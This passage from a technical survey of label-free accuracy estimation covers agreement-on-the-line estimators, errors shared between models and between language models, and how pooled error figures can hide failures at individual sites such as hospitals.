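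The points fit a line better after the *probit transform* $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a gain of a few points near 100% counts for as much as a large gain in the middle of the scale. With slope $a$ and bias $b$, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S) + b.$$

Baek and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for agreement. Each point is now a pair of models, with their agreement on the source on one axis and their agreement on the target on the other. They report three properties:

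1. When the accuracies lie close to a line, so do the agreements. "Close" here means an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line explains) of at least 0.95.
2. When both fits are this good, the two lines have almost the same slope and bias.
3. When the accuracies fit a line poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 or less, so do the agreements.

They call this pattern *agreement-on-the-line*. It is useful in practice because of the second property, which lets a team fit the agreement line without labels and use it in place of the accuracy line. The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.75 are only a convenient way to sort the results. Over a wider range of data, the two lines gradually became more alike as $R^2$ rose.

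The evidence covers more than 20 shifts and hundreds of independently trained networks. Baek and colleagues show eight shifts in detail. They use at least 150 models for each of seven shifts and about 50 for ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Six of the eight have strong linear fits. CIFAR-10, which appears in four of them, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last two columns of the table give the results of applying each fitted line to a model with 80% source accuracy.

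| Shift | Accuracy line (slope, bias) | Agreement line (slope, bias) | Target accuracy from accuracy line | Target accuracy from agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 68.2% | 68.9% |
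| CIFAR-10, artificial snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 73.8% | 75.2% |

The lines are close, but at this source accuracy the agreement line gives the higher figure in all six rows, by 2 points or less except on CIFAR-10.2, where the difference is more than 4 points. Because the errors all have the same sign, averaging over several such targets would not cancel them.

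Take an FMoW model that gets 60% of source images right. The probit of 60% is 0.253, and the agreement line gives

$$0.954 \times 0.253 - 0.121 \approx 0.121,$$

which corresponds to 54.8%. The accuracy line, which nobody could draw without target labels, gives 0.078, or 53.1%. The estimate is therefore 1.7 points too high. The slopes are almost identical here, so nearly all of the error comes from the bias. Baek and colleagues tested only the slopes for a significant difference, by refitting both lines on 1,000 random sets of ten models, and found one only on CIFAR-10.2.

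Baek and colleagues found that the lines match even for pairs of bad models. It isn't obvious why, since accuracy is agreement with a perfect classifier, which might suggest a match only among very good models. The match seems to depend on the type of model. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other classical methods often have a straight agreement line, but its slope and bias differ from those of their accuracy line.

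### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues propose two estimators. ALine-S, the simpler one, requires a set of models, labelled validation data from the source and unlabelled data from the target. It has four steps:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on the source.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models, once on the source and once on the target.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line through the pairs by least squares. This gives $a$ and $b$.
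4. Put each model's source accuracy into the line, as in the FMoW example, and transform the result back into a percentage.

ALine-S uses the target data only to find the line. Two models with the same source accuracy therefore get the same estimate, even if one of them disagrees with every other model at the new site. ALine-D uses that information. It averages the accuracy line over two models, $h$ and $h'$, and replaces $b$ with its value from the same pair's agreements:

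$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h'))\big] = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_T) + a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h'))\big] - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_S)\Big).$$

A team can measure every term on the right-hand side without target labels. The large bracket is the gap between accuracy and agreement on the source. DoC assumes that a model's overconfidence is the same on source and target. ALine-D similarly assumes that the gap on the target equals the gap on the source multiplied by $a$.

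Suppose models A and B have source accuracies of 60% and 56%, and agree on 65% of the source and 60% of the target. With the FMoW slope, the right-hand side is

$$0.253 + 0.954 \times (0.202 - 0.385) \approx 0.08,$$

which corresponds to 53%. The models agree on 60% of the target inputs, but ALine-D puts their typical accuracy 7 points lower, because on the source they also agreed more often than they were right.

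This equation gives only the average of the two models. An average of 0.08 fits accuracies of 55.6% for A and 50.8% for B, whose probits are 0.14 and 0.02. It fits 61.0% and 45.2% equally well. A third model, C, adds two more equations. If the average is 0.04 for A and C and −0.02 for B and C, one can add A's two averages and subtract the one without A:

$$0.08 + 0.04 - (-0.02) = 0.14.$$

So A's estimate is 55.6%, and the same method gives 50.8% for B and 47.6% for C. ALine-D needs at least three models because two would give only one equation for two unknown accuracies, and only one point for the agreement line, which is not enough to fit a slope. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns (the 161 FMoW models give 12,880 equations), and ALine-D takes the least-squares solution.

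### Results where the line holds

The next table gives the MAE in points for the shifts with a strong line. Baek and colleagues used the negative-entropy version of ATC and the direct version of DoC, and took the better of the results with and without temperature scaling.

| Target set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC, direct | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
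| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, changed saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 4.14 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |

ALine-D has the smallest error on six of the eight sets. Its lead over ATC is large only on RxRx1, and on ImageNetV2 its error is nearly twice ATC's. ATC's estimates were worst for models with low target accuracy, while ALine-D's were about equally good for accurate and inaccurate models. Part of ALine-D's advantage in average error therefore comes from models too inaccurate for a hospital to consider using.

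Each figure here is an average over many models on one target set, whereas Garg and colleagues kept a model fixed and averaged over many target sets, so the averages are not directly comparable. The FMoW result of 1.30 points shows that one agreement line suited 161 models on one shifted set, but not how much the error would vary between regions.

Plain agreement is much better at ranking models than at estimating their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such predictors, reports a rank correlation of 0.979 between agreement and accuracy on RxRx1, even though the models were badly calibrated there. In experiments by Baek and colleagues, accuracy estimates from plain agreement were off by 8.69 points on the same dataset.

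(Baek and colleagues also print the DoC formula with the wrong sign, but their DoC error on FMoW is probably too small to have come from that formula.)

A hospital with one model to assess doesn't have to train another 160, because Baek and colleagues found that the estimation error was already low with fewer than 15 models on the three shifts for which they varied the number. When they used only copies of a single network saved at different points in its training, the MAE was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independently trained models. Someone who buys a finished model may need to get these copies from the developer. Mixing architectures gave better estimates on two CIFAR-10 shifts, but on FMoW ten networks of one type did better than ten of different types.

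### Errors that models share

Two models can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. With 62 classes, as in FMoW, two wrong models will often choose different wrong classes. In a two-class task such as tumour detection, two wrong models always agree. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the inputs, then

$$\mathrm{Agr} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2s.$$

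Two models with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of inputs if their errors are independent, because then $s$ is 4%. If they err on the same inputs, $s$ is 20% and they agree on everything.

ALine overestimates accuracy when models share more of their errors at the new site than they did on the source data. Errors shared equally in both places do no harm, because the source agreements already include them. Suppose two models have 80% accuracy and 68% agreement on the source, and both fall to 70% accuracy at the site. If their errors remain independent, they agree on 58% of the scans there. With $a = 1$ for simplicity, ALine-D's equation gives 71.8%, close to the true 70%. Now suppose that both models misread the same 20% of scans, and each makes further errors of its own on another 10%. Their accuracy is still 70%, but they agree on 80% of the scans, so the equation gives 88.8%.

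A spurious feature can have this effect. In the earlier example of a mark on the film, every model that relies on the mark is wrong about the same patients once the mark becomes misleading. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Accuracy on the Curve*, using 500 models for each of several datasets. In each source, 90% of the data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the target contained equal shares of both. In three of the datasets, the class was linked to a spurious feature, such as most cats appearing indoors and most dogs outdoors. In three others, the minority was rare but the class had no such link.

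Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without a spurious feature but was higher than accuracy with one. Liang and colleagues conclude that an agreement-based estimate would "*systematically overestimate*" accuracy on the target. They attribute this to different models picking up the same spurious feature, so that their errors are no longer independent.

The accuracies also lay on a curve instead of a line, and the probit transform straightened it only for the datasets without a spurious feature. When Liang and colleagues strengthened the spurious link while keeping the number of training images fixed, the curve became more pronounced. Over part of its range, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the source and half of the target. A model that scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority has 87% source accuracy and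 75% target accuracy. Another that scores 95% and 40% has a higher source accuracy, 89.5%, but a lower target accuracy, 67.5%. The reversal could be larger at a hospital whose patients mostly resemble the source's minority.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Shared errors are a particular concern with *foundation models*, which developers train on very broad data and then adjust, or fine-tune, for a particular task. Copies of one foundation model start out identical and may change little during fine-tuning, so they could make the same mistakes at a new site. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the copies differ: starting the new final layer, or head, from different random values, changing the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random tenth of the data.

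All three produced straight agreement lines in the tests on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, but only random heads reliably produced lines that matched the accuracy lines. With the other two, agreement fell too little from source to target, so the agreement line predicted too small a loss of accuracy. The table shows the ALine-D errors for CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and for two small language models on text. The errors are percentages of the true accuracy, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 50% is 5 points.

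| How the copies differ | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from a new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subsets of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The CLIP results come from copies in which only the head was trainable. When all of CLIP was trainable, random heads still gave the lowest average error on corrupted CIFAR-10, but that error was 29%. How the copies are made to differ matters much less for networks trained from scratch over many passes through the data, because they diverge by the end of training anyway.

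Copies of different foundation models can also form a usable set. Fine-tuned language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families lay on the same accuracy line, and their agreements matched it. With a mixed set of this kind, ALine-D had an error of 3.6% on the questions about Reddit posts, compared with 9.2% for DoC and 19.1% for ATC. With CLIP on FMoW, ALine-D had the largest error, at 14.3%, compared with 12.2% for ATC, 8.8% for DoC and 7.3% for ALine-S. The evidence for using agreement to estimate the accuracy of foundation models is therefore stronger for text than for images.

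### Noisy labels and a reversed line

Training on incorrect labels can make the accuracy line slope downwards, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this result with more than 400 models on a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the class. They also corrupted training labels with probability 0.5. Among models that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. The two rose together when the labels were clean and, though less closely, when the labels were noisy but the models had not memorised them all, for example because training stopped early.

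Memorising a wrong label requires a model to use details that have nothing to do with the class. These details do little damage on the source but can mislead the model when they change at a new site. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that uses $k$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Let $\gamma$ be the strength with which the shift pushes against those weights on average, $\sigma$ the random spread of the shift, and $C$ the highest score that the classifier gives any example. If $C \le \tau\gamma k$, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least

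$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

With $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, this minimum is 12% for 25 irrelevant features and 89% for 50. In the simulations, more training data raised source accuracy with or without label noise, but it lowered target accuracy when labels were noisy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

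The satellite experiment had an unusually high label error rate, and the experiments concern accuracy, not agreement. It is unclear whether the agreement line would also slope downwards in such a case. If it still sloped upwards, ALine would give the highest estimates to the worst models.

### Checking for a line

Baek and colleagues recommend checking the agreements first and trusting the estimate only if they lie on a line. In their experiments, the agreements clearly failed this test for the tumour slides and the wildlife cameras, where their $R^2$ was 0.23 and 0.42. AC, DoC and ATC have no comparable test.

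The cut-off for $R^2$ should be strict, because ALine-D can be inaccurate even when the fit looks good. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* leaves out shifts with an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less from its main comparison and reports them separately. On one of these, a set of artificially blurred photographs with an $R^2$ of 0.93, ALine-D's relative error was 66%, against 25% for ATC. ATC was the better method on most of the excluded shifts, so it is a reasonable fallback when the check fails. A low $R^2$ can also mean that the models are too similar in quality to show any line, which is why the experiments included copies trained for different lengths of time.

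Passing the check does not show that the agreement line matches the accuracy line, which can't be seen without target labels. On CIFAR-10.2, both lines had an $R^2$ above 0.99, yet ALine-D was off by almost 4 points. Agreement was also strongly linear among the CLIP copies that differed only in the order of their training data, as it is among many classical models, but in both cases the slope is wrong for accuracy. The curved accuracy trends that Liang and colleagues found are easier to notice because the agreements were curved too.

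Like AC, DoC and ATC, agreement cannot detect concept shift when the inputs stay the same. Each model then makes the same predictions as before, so the agreements, the $R^2$ and the estimate stay the same even if accuracy changes. The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues therefore applies to several models as well as to one.

### When consensus signals a correct answer

Some developers use agreement to judge individual answers. They put a question to several language models, or to one model several times, and treat consensus as a sign that the answer is right. Judging individual answers is harder than estimating overall accuracy, because errors on different questions can't cancel out.

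*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) derives a condition under which consensus guarantees a correct answer. Suppose a model answers the same question many times, a share $p$ of its answers are right, and no single wrong answer has a share above $(1-p)/L$. A wrong answer's share is then at most $1/L$, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If the errors are spread widely enough for $L = 2$, any answer given more than half the time is correct. In a two-class task there is only one possible wrong answer, so $L$ is 1 and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

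Measuring $L$ requires knowing the right answers. Khanbayov and Kurban knew them because they generated their charts from known data. They drew each chart in eight styles and asked three models the same question about every version. Among the questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75% agreement. Agreement was still a useful signal, since a correct consensus had higher agreement than an incorrect one in 86% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model.

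Different language models also make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. On a benchmark of Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

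Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A smaller test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with three from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All three pairs shared wrong answers more often than expected, though the difference was not statistically significant for one pair. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that all the models agree on one wrong answer, since no agreement signal can reveal that error. A single model can also repeat the same error. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) found financial questions to which models gave identical wrong answers however the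 question was varied.

Training a model to agree with itself can make agreement a less reliable guide to accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of their models on its own majority answers, without the correct ones, and tested it on two kinds of chart that were not in the fine-tuning data. In all five runs, its agreement rose while the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 points, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have concluded that the model was improving. The result comes from synthetic charts and a single model, and earlier work on natural images had reported gains from similar training.

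## Why a good pooled estimate can be wrong at every site

AC, DoC, ATC and ALine each give one accuracy figure for one set of unlabelled inputs. If the set mixes scans from several hospitals, that figure can be right for the mixture but wrong for every hospital in it. For AC, DoC and ATC, simple arithmetic relates the pooled error to the errors at the individual hospitals.

### The pooled error as a weighted mean

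Suppose a pooled set combines several sites, and site $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the inputs. AC is an average over inputs, so the pooled AC is the mean of the site ACs with weights $w_j$. ATC averages a flag that marks whether an input's score reaches the threshold, which is the same at every site. DoC adds a constant from the source to AC, and a constant averages to itself. The true accuracy is an average over inputs too. If $e_j$ is the signed error at site $j$, then

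$$e_{\text{pool}} = \sum_j w_j e_j, \qquad |e_{\text{pool}}| \le \sum_j w_j |e_j|.$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if no two sites have errors of opposite sign. Otherwise, the absolute pooled error is smaller than the size-weighted average of the absolute site errors, and the pooled error can be zero even when the site errors are large.

Suppose three hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans. The model's true accuracy is 90% at the first, 80% at the second and 70% at the third, and the estimate is 80% for each. The signed errors are −10, 0 and +10 points, so the pooled error is zero, but the MAE across sites is 6.7 points. A health service that requires 75% accuracy would use these estimates to approve the model at all three hospitals, and it would be wrong about the third. Without the second hospital, the pooled error would still be zero, but the estimate would be 10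 points off at both remaining sites.

A large error at a small site also has little effect on the pooled estimate, even if no other site's error offsets it. If the third hospital supplied 2% of the scans, its 10-point error would change the pooled error by only 0.2 points.

ALine's pooled estimate generally isn't the average of its site estimates. Agreement is an average over inputs, but ALine fits its line after a probit transform, and the transform of an average is not the average of the transforms. Suppose two models have 80% accuracy and 68% agreement on the source, and the slope is 1. If they agree on 90% of the inputs at one site and 50% at another of equal size, ALine-D's equation gives 95.1% and 64.6%, which average 79.8%. On the pooled data the models agree on 70% of inputs, and the same equation gives 81.5%. Both site estimates could therefore be exact while the pooled estimate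 is 1.7 points too high, which is impossible for AC, DoC or ATC. Conversely, a pooled ALine error of zero doesn't show that the site errors average to zero. The slope may also differ between sites, so a team that wants an ALine estimate for one hospital has to fit the line on that hospital's data.

### Which error a published table reports

"Estimation error" can mean at least four things, and in the three-hospital example they range from 0 to 10 points.

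| Measure | Calculation | Three-hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled error | Estimate for the mixed set minus its true accuracy | 0 |
| MAE over benchmark sets | Average size of the error over several test sets, each of which may be a pool | 0, if the hospitals form one set |
| MAE over sites | Average size of the error over individual sites | 6.7 |
| Worst-site error | Largest error at any site | 10 |

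Baek and colleagues report MAE, which for a dataset that mixes sites is the size of the pooled error, averaged over models. Garg and colleagues average over target sets. Some of these are single sites, such as the FMoW regions, but many are corrupted copies of the same photographs and don't correspond to any place. Their scatter plots show individual target sets, so readers can look for outliers, but neither paper's main table has a column for the worst site.

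### Comparing an estimator with a constant

An MAE over sites is hard to judge without knowing how much accuracy varies between them. If the model's accuracy were between 78% and 82% at every hospital, guessing 80% for all of them would be off by at most 2 points. An estimator with an MAE of 3 points would be useless there, but very good if accuracies ranged from 50% to 95%. To be useful across sites, an estimator has to beat the best constant guess, which for MAE is the median of the true site accuracies. A new hospital doesn't know that median, but benchmark researchers can calculate it from their labels. The tables of Garg and colleagues and Baek and colleagues don't include this baseline.

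In the three-hospital example, the estimator is itself a constant. Estimates that vary are not necessarily better. With 90%, 70% and 80% for the three hospitals, the MAE is again 6.7 points, and the 75% rule now goes wrong twice, because it rejects the second hospital and admits the third. For squared errors there is an exact condition. If an estimator's errors average to zero over equally weighted sites, it beats the best constant when

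$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}, \mathrm{Acc})}{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}})} > \frac12.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of a line that predicts true accuracy from the estimate. For the estimates to beat the constant, a hospital whose estimate is 10 points higher than another's must on average have a true accuracy more than 5 points higher. For the estimates of 90%, 70% and 80%, the slope is exactly one half, so they tie with the constant.

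Another option is to test whether the estimates rank the sites correctly, which a constant estimate cannot do. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) trains a second classifier to predict which answers are wrong, subtracts the share of predicted errors from one to estimate accuracy, and measures the rank correlation between these estimates and the true accuracies over held-out datasets. But rank correlation does not detect bias. Estimates of 100%, 90% and 80% would rank the three hospitals perfectly, although each is 10 points too high and the third hospital would still be admitted.

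### Bias and noise at a small site

Part of the error at a site is chance. Suppose ATC's flag differs from the model's actual correctness on a share $d$ of images. Each such image moves the estimate up or down by $1/n$ at a site with $n$ images. If the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the estimate is unbiased, but they will rarely occur in exactly equal numbers. The average size of the resulting error is about

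$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{n}} \approx 0.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{0.3}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

for $d = 30\%$ and 200 images. An unbiased estimate therefore still misses the measured accuracy by about 3.1 points on average. With 2,000 images the figure is 1.0 point, and for a pool of fifty 200-image sites it is 0.4 points. So a pooled error would usually look better than the site errors even if the estimator had no bias anywhere.

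More unlabelled data doesn't remove bias. Suppose that at some site ATC counts the model as right on 20% of the images when it is wrong, and as wrong on another 10% when it is right. ATC misjudges 30% of the images, but the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, so it overestimates accuracy by 10 points on average. With 200 images the error varies around that average with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and with two million the estimate is almost exactly 10 points too high.

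Suppose there are $J$ sites that contribute equally to the pool, site $j$ has bias $b_j$, and the average bias is $\bar b$. The expected mean squared error over sites is then

$$\bar b^{\,2} \;+\; \frac1J\sum_j (b_j-\bar b)^2 \;+\; \frac1J\sum_j \frac{d_j-b_j^2}{n_j}.$$

On a large pool, the pooled error is close to $\bar b$. It does not include the middle term, the variation in bias between sites, which is the whole problem in the three-hospital example. Researchers with labels can estimate the last term and subtract it, which would show how much of a site's MAE is noise.

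### Multicalibration

A confidence of 80% on every scan is perfectly calibrated on the three hospitals combined, since 80% of the pooled predictions are right, but miscalibrated at the first and the third. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same weakness in lending, where a lender could give every member of a group the group's average chance of repaying a loan and still be calibrated on the group. The paper proposes a stronger condition called *multicalibration*.

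Their definition covers predictions of any yes-or-no event, and here the event is that the model's answer is right. Confidence is $\alpha$-calibrated on a group $S$ if, for every value $v$, the share of right answers among members of $S$ with confidence $v$ is within $\alpha$ of $v$ (the formal version exempts a small fraction of the group). It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if this holds in each of them. The groups may overlap, so "patients over 70" and "scans from portable machines" can both belong to the collection. If the collection includes a particular hospital, AC's error there is at most about $\alpha$.

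Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a group and a confidence level at which the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. It can start from any existing predictor and doesn't increase its squared error. Their first bound on the number of labelled examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of $1/(\alpha\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. They then improve this bound, but small groups still require many labelled examples.

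The guarantee covers a new hospital only if its patients correspond to one of the groups in the source. A hospital that treats only people over 70 is covered if that group was in the collection, its patients are typical of the group, and the probability of each label given the input is the same as in the source. A laboratory that uses a stain absent from the source is not covered.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit with a practical method in *Suitability Filter*. Their filter tests whether accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is more than a chosen margin below the source test accuracy. A logistic regression, fitted on separate labelled source data, turns signals such as confidence and entropy into a probability that each answer is right. Pouget and colleagues suggest multicalibration when the target is a subpopulation of the source, such as borrowers with short credit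 histories. When that can't be assumed, they rely on continuing checks and adjusted margins.

The filter compares averages of these probabilities, so its result for a pool may not hold for each site in it. With a source accuracy of 82% and a margin of 5 points, the three-hospital pool, at 80%, is suitable, but the third hospital, at 70%, is not.

### A pooled error that came mostly from one agent

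*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) reports a real case of this. The agents are language models that work through a task in many steps. The audited predictor uses the first steps of a run to predict whether the run will succeed or fail, so that a developer can stop it early. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software-repair tasks, training the predictor on nine agents and applying it to the tenth, for each agent in turn. The reported gap is the average confidence at the moment of stopping minus the share of those predictions that came true. This is the signed error of AC, with agents in place of hospitals.

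For predictions of success, the pooled gap between the predictor's confidence and its accuracy was 1.9 points. For the agent gpt-5-mini, the gap was 18.6 points, since the predictor was about 97% confident and right 78% of the time. That agent accounted for 235 of the 2,465 success predictions, so it contributed about 1.8 of the 1.9 points, and the other nine agents together had a gap of roughly 0.2. Someone who used the predictor on gpt-5-mini would have learned almost nothing from the pooled figure about how reliable the predictor was for that agent.

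For predictions of failure, the pooled gap of 10.6 points was too pessimistic for most agents. All 25 failure predictions for gemini-3-pro were wrong because all its test runs succeeded. Those 25 predictions were 7% of the failure predictions but contributed 6.7 of the 10.6 points.

Some of this is label shift, because agents differ in how often they succeed. Cao corrected for it using each agent's true success rate. This correction requires labels, so it is useful only for diagnosis. The pooled gaps fell to 1.7 points for success and 4.2 for failure. Three gaps for single agents stayed above 10 points: 14.2 for gpt-5-mini on success, and 11.1 and 10.5 for two Claude models on failure. The two Claude figures are much less certain because they are based on only 61 and 41 predictions.

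The audit doesn't show that such errors are common. When Cao trained one predictor on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, the median difference between the two corrected gaps was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure, both below the 5 points he had set in advance as a sign of broad variation. The large errors for gpt-5-mini and one of the Claude models persisted when he varied the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold, but he could not reproduce them on a second benchmark. So a pooled figure may be a fair guide for most sites but badly wrong for one or two, and we can't tell which ones from the figure alone.

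### Failures inside a single site

Even one hospital's data pools different wards, scanners and patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for parts of a target set where accuracy-on-the-line reverses, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which target examples each model got right, and used an optimiser to choose a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset. They then checked the correlation on models not used to select the subset. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

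| Target set | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, one hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Terra Incognita, one wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. Accuracy on the whole set is a weighted mean of accuracy on the selected and remaining images, so the remaining 23% must have produced the positive trend. At the wildlife camera, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The others showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, more like the training images.

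Hard or mislabelled images don't explain the result, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong. The trend stayed positive in random subsets. When the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families, the reversal was weaker but still present.

The search needed the target labels, so a hospital could not use it to find its own weak spots in advance. It also targeted the worst subset of each size, so the result doesn't show that a typical ward or patient group behaves this way. On the X-rays, the subset differed only modestly from the whole set in the attributes that Salaudeen and colleagues could check. The prevalence of one category of pleural disease was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation, and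 in the conference version that it "can be" one. The milder wording fits the table better, since the reversed part of PACS is only 6%.

Salaudeen and colleagues did not test agreement between models. However, an ALine line fitted on the whole pool could rank the models in the wrong order for a group of patients whose X-rays resemble the selected ones. Noisy training labels create the same risk.

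## Satellite images, region by region

Every FMoW image is tagged with its region and year, so researchers can divide the shifted images into folds and check a label-free method on each one. Pouget and colleagues tested their suitability filter this way on 30 shifted folds. Unlike AC, DoC, ATC or ALine, the filter tests only whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin $m$ and doesn't estimate accuracy itself. That may be enough for a user who only has to decide whether to adopt a model.

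### From twelve signals to one decision

The filter needs two labelled sets from the source, one for fitting and one for testing, along with the user's unlabelled images. For each image it computes twelve signals from the model's output. Five describe the softmax probabilities: the largest one, their standard deviation, their entropy, the ratio of the top two, and the sum of the largest tenth of them. Four describe the raw scores: their mean, their maximum, their standard deviation and the gap between the top two. The other three are the cross-entropy loss the model would incur if its own prediction were the true label, the difference between that loss and the loss for the runner-up class, and the *energy*,

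$$-\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is low when at least one raw score is high.

These twelve signals rank images in only nine different ways, because some are simple functions of others. The loss is minus the logarithm of the largest probability, the gap between the top two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and the loss difference is that gap with the opposite sign. The energy and the mean and maximum raw scores carry information that confidence lacks, because adding the same amount to every raw score changes these three signals but not the softmax probabilities.

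A logistic regression then combines the signals $s_1,\dots,s_{12}$ into an estimated probability that the model's prediction is correct:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k s_k(x))}}.$$

Pouget and colleagues choose the weights $\beta$ on the labelled fitting set, where they know which predictions were right. This gives a corrected confidence, and averaging it over the user's images would give an accuracy estimate, as in AC.

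The filter doesn't use that average as an estimate. It compares it with the average on the source test set in a *non-inferiority test*, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model still works. If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the expected values of $p_c$ on source and target, the null hypothesis is that there has been a deterioration:

$$H_0:\ \mu_T < \mu_S - m.$$

With sample averages $\hat\mu$, sample standard deviations $\sigma$ and set sizes $n$, the test statistic is

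$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_T-\hat\mu_S+m}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2/n_T+\sigma_S^2/n_S}}.$$

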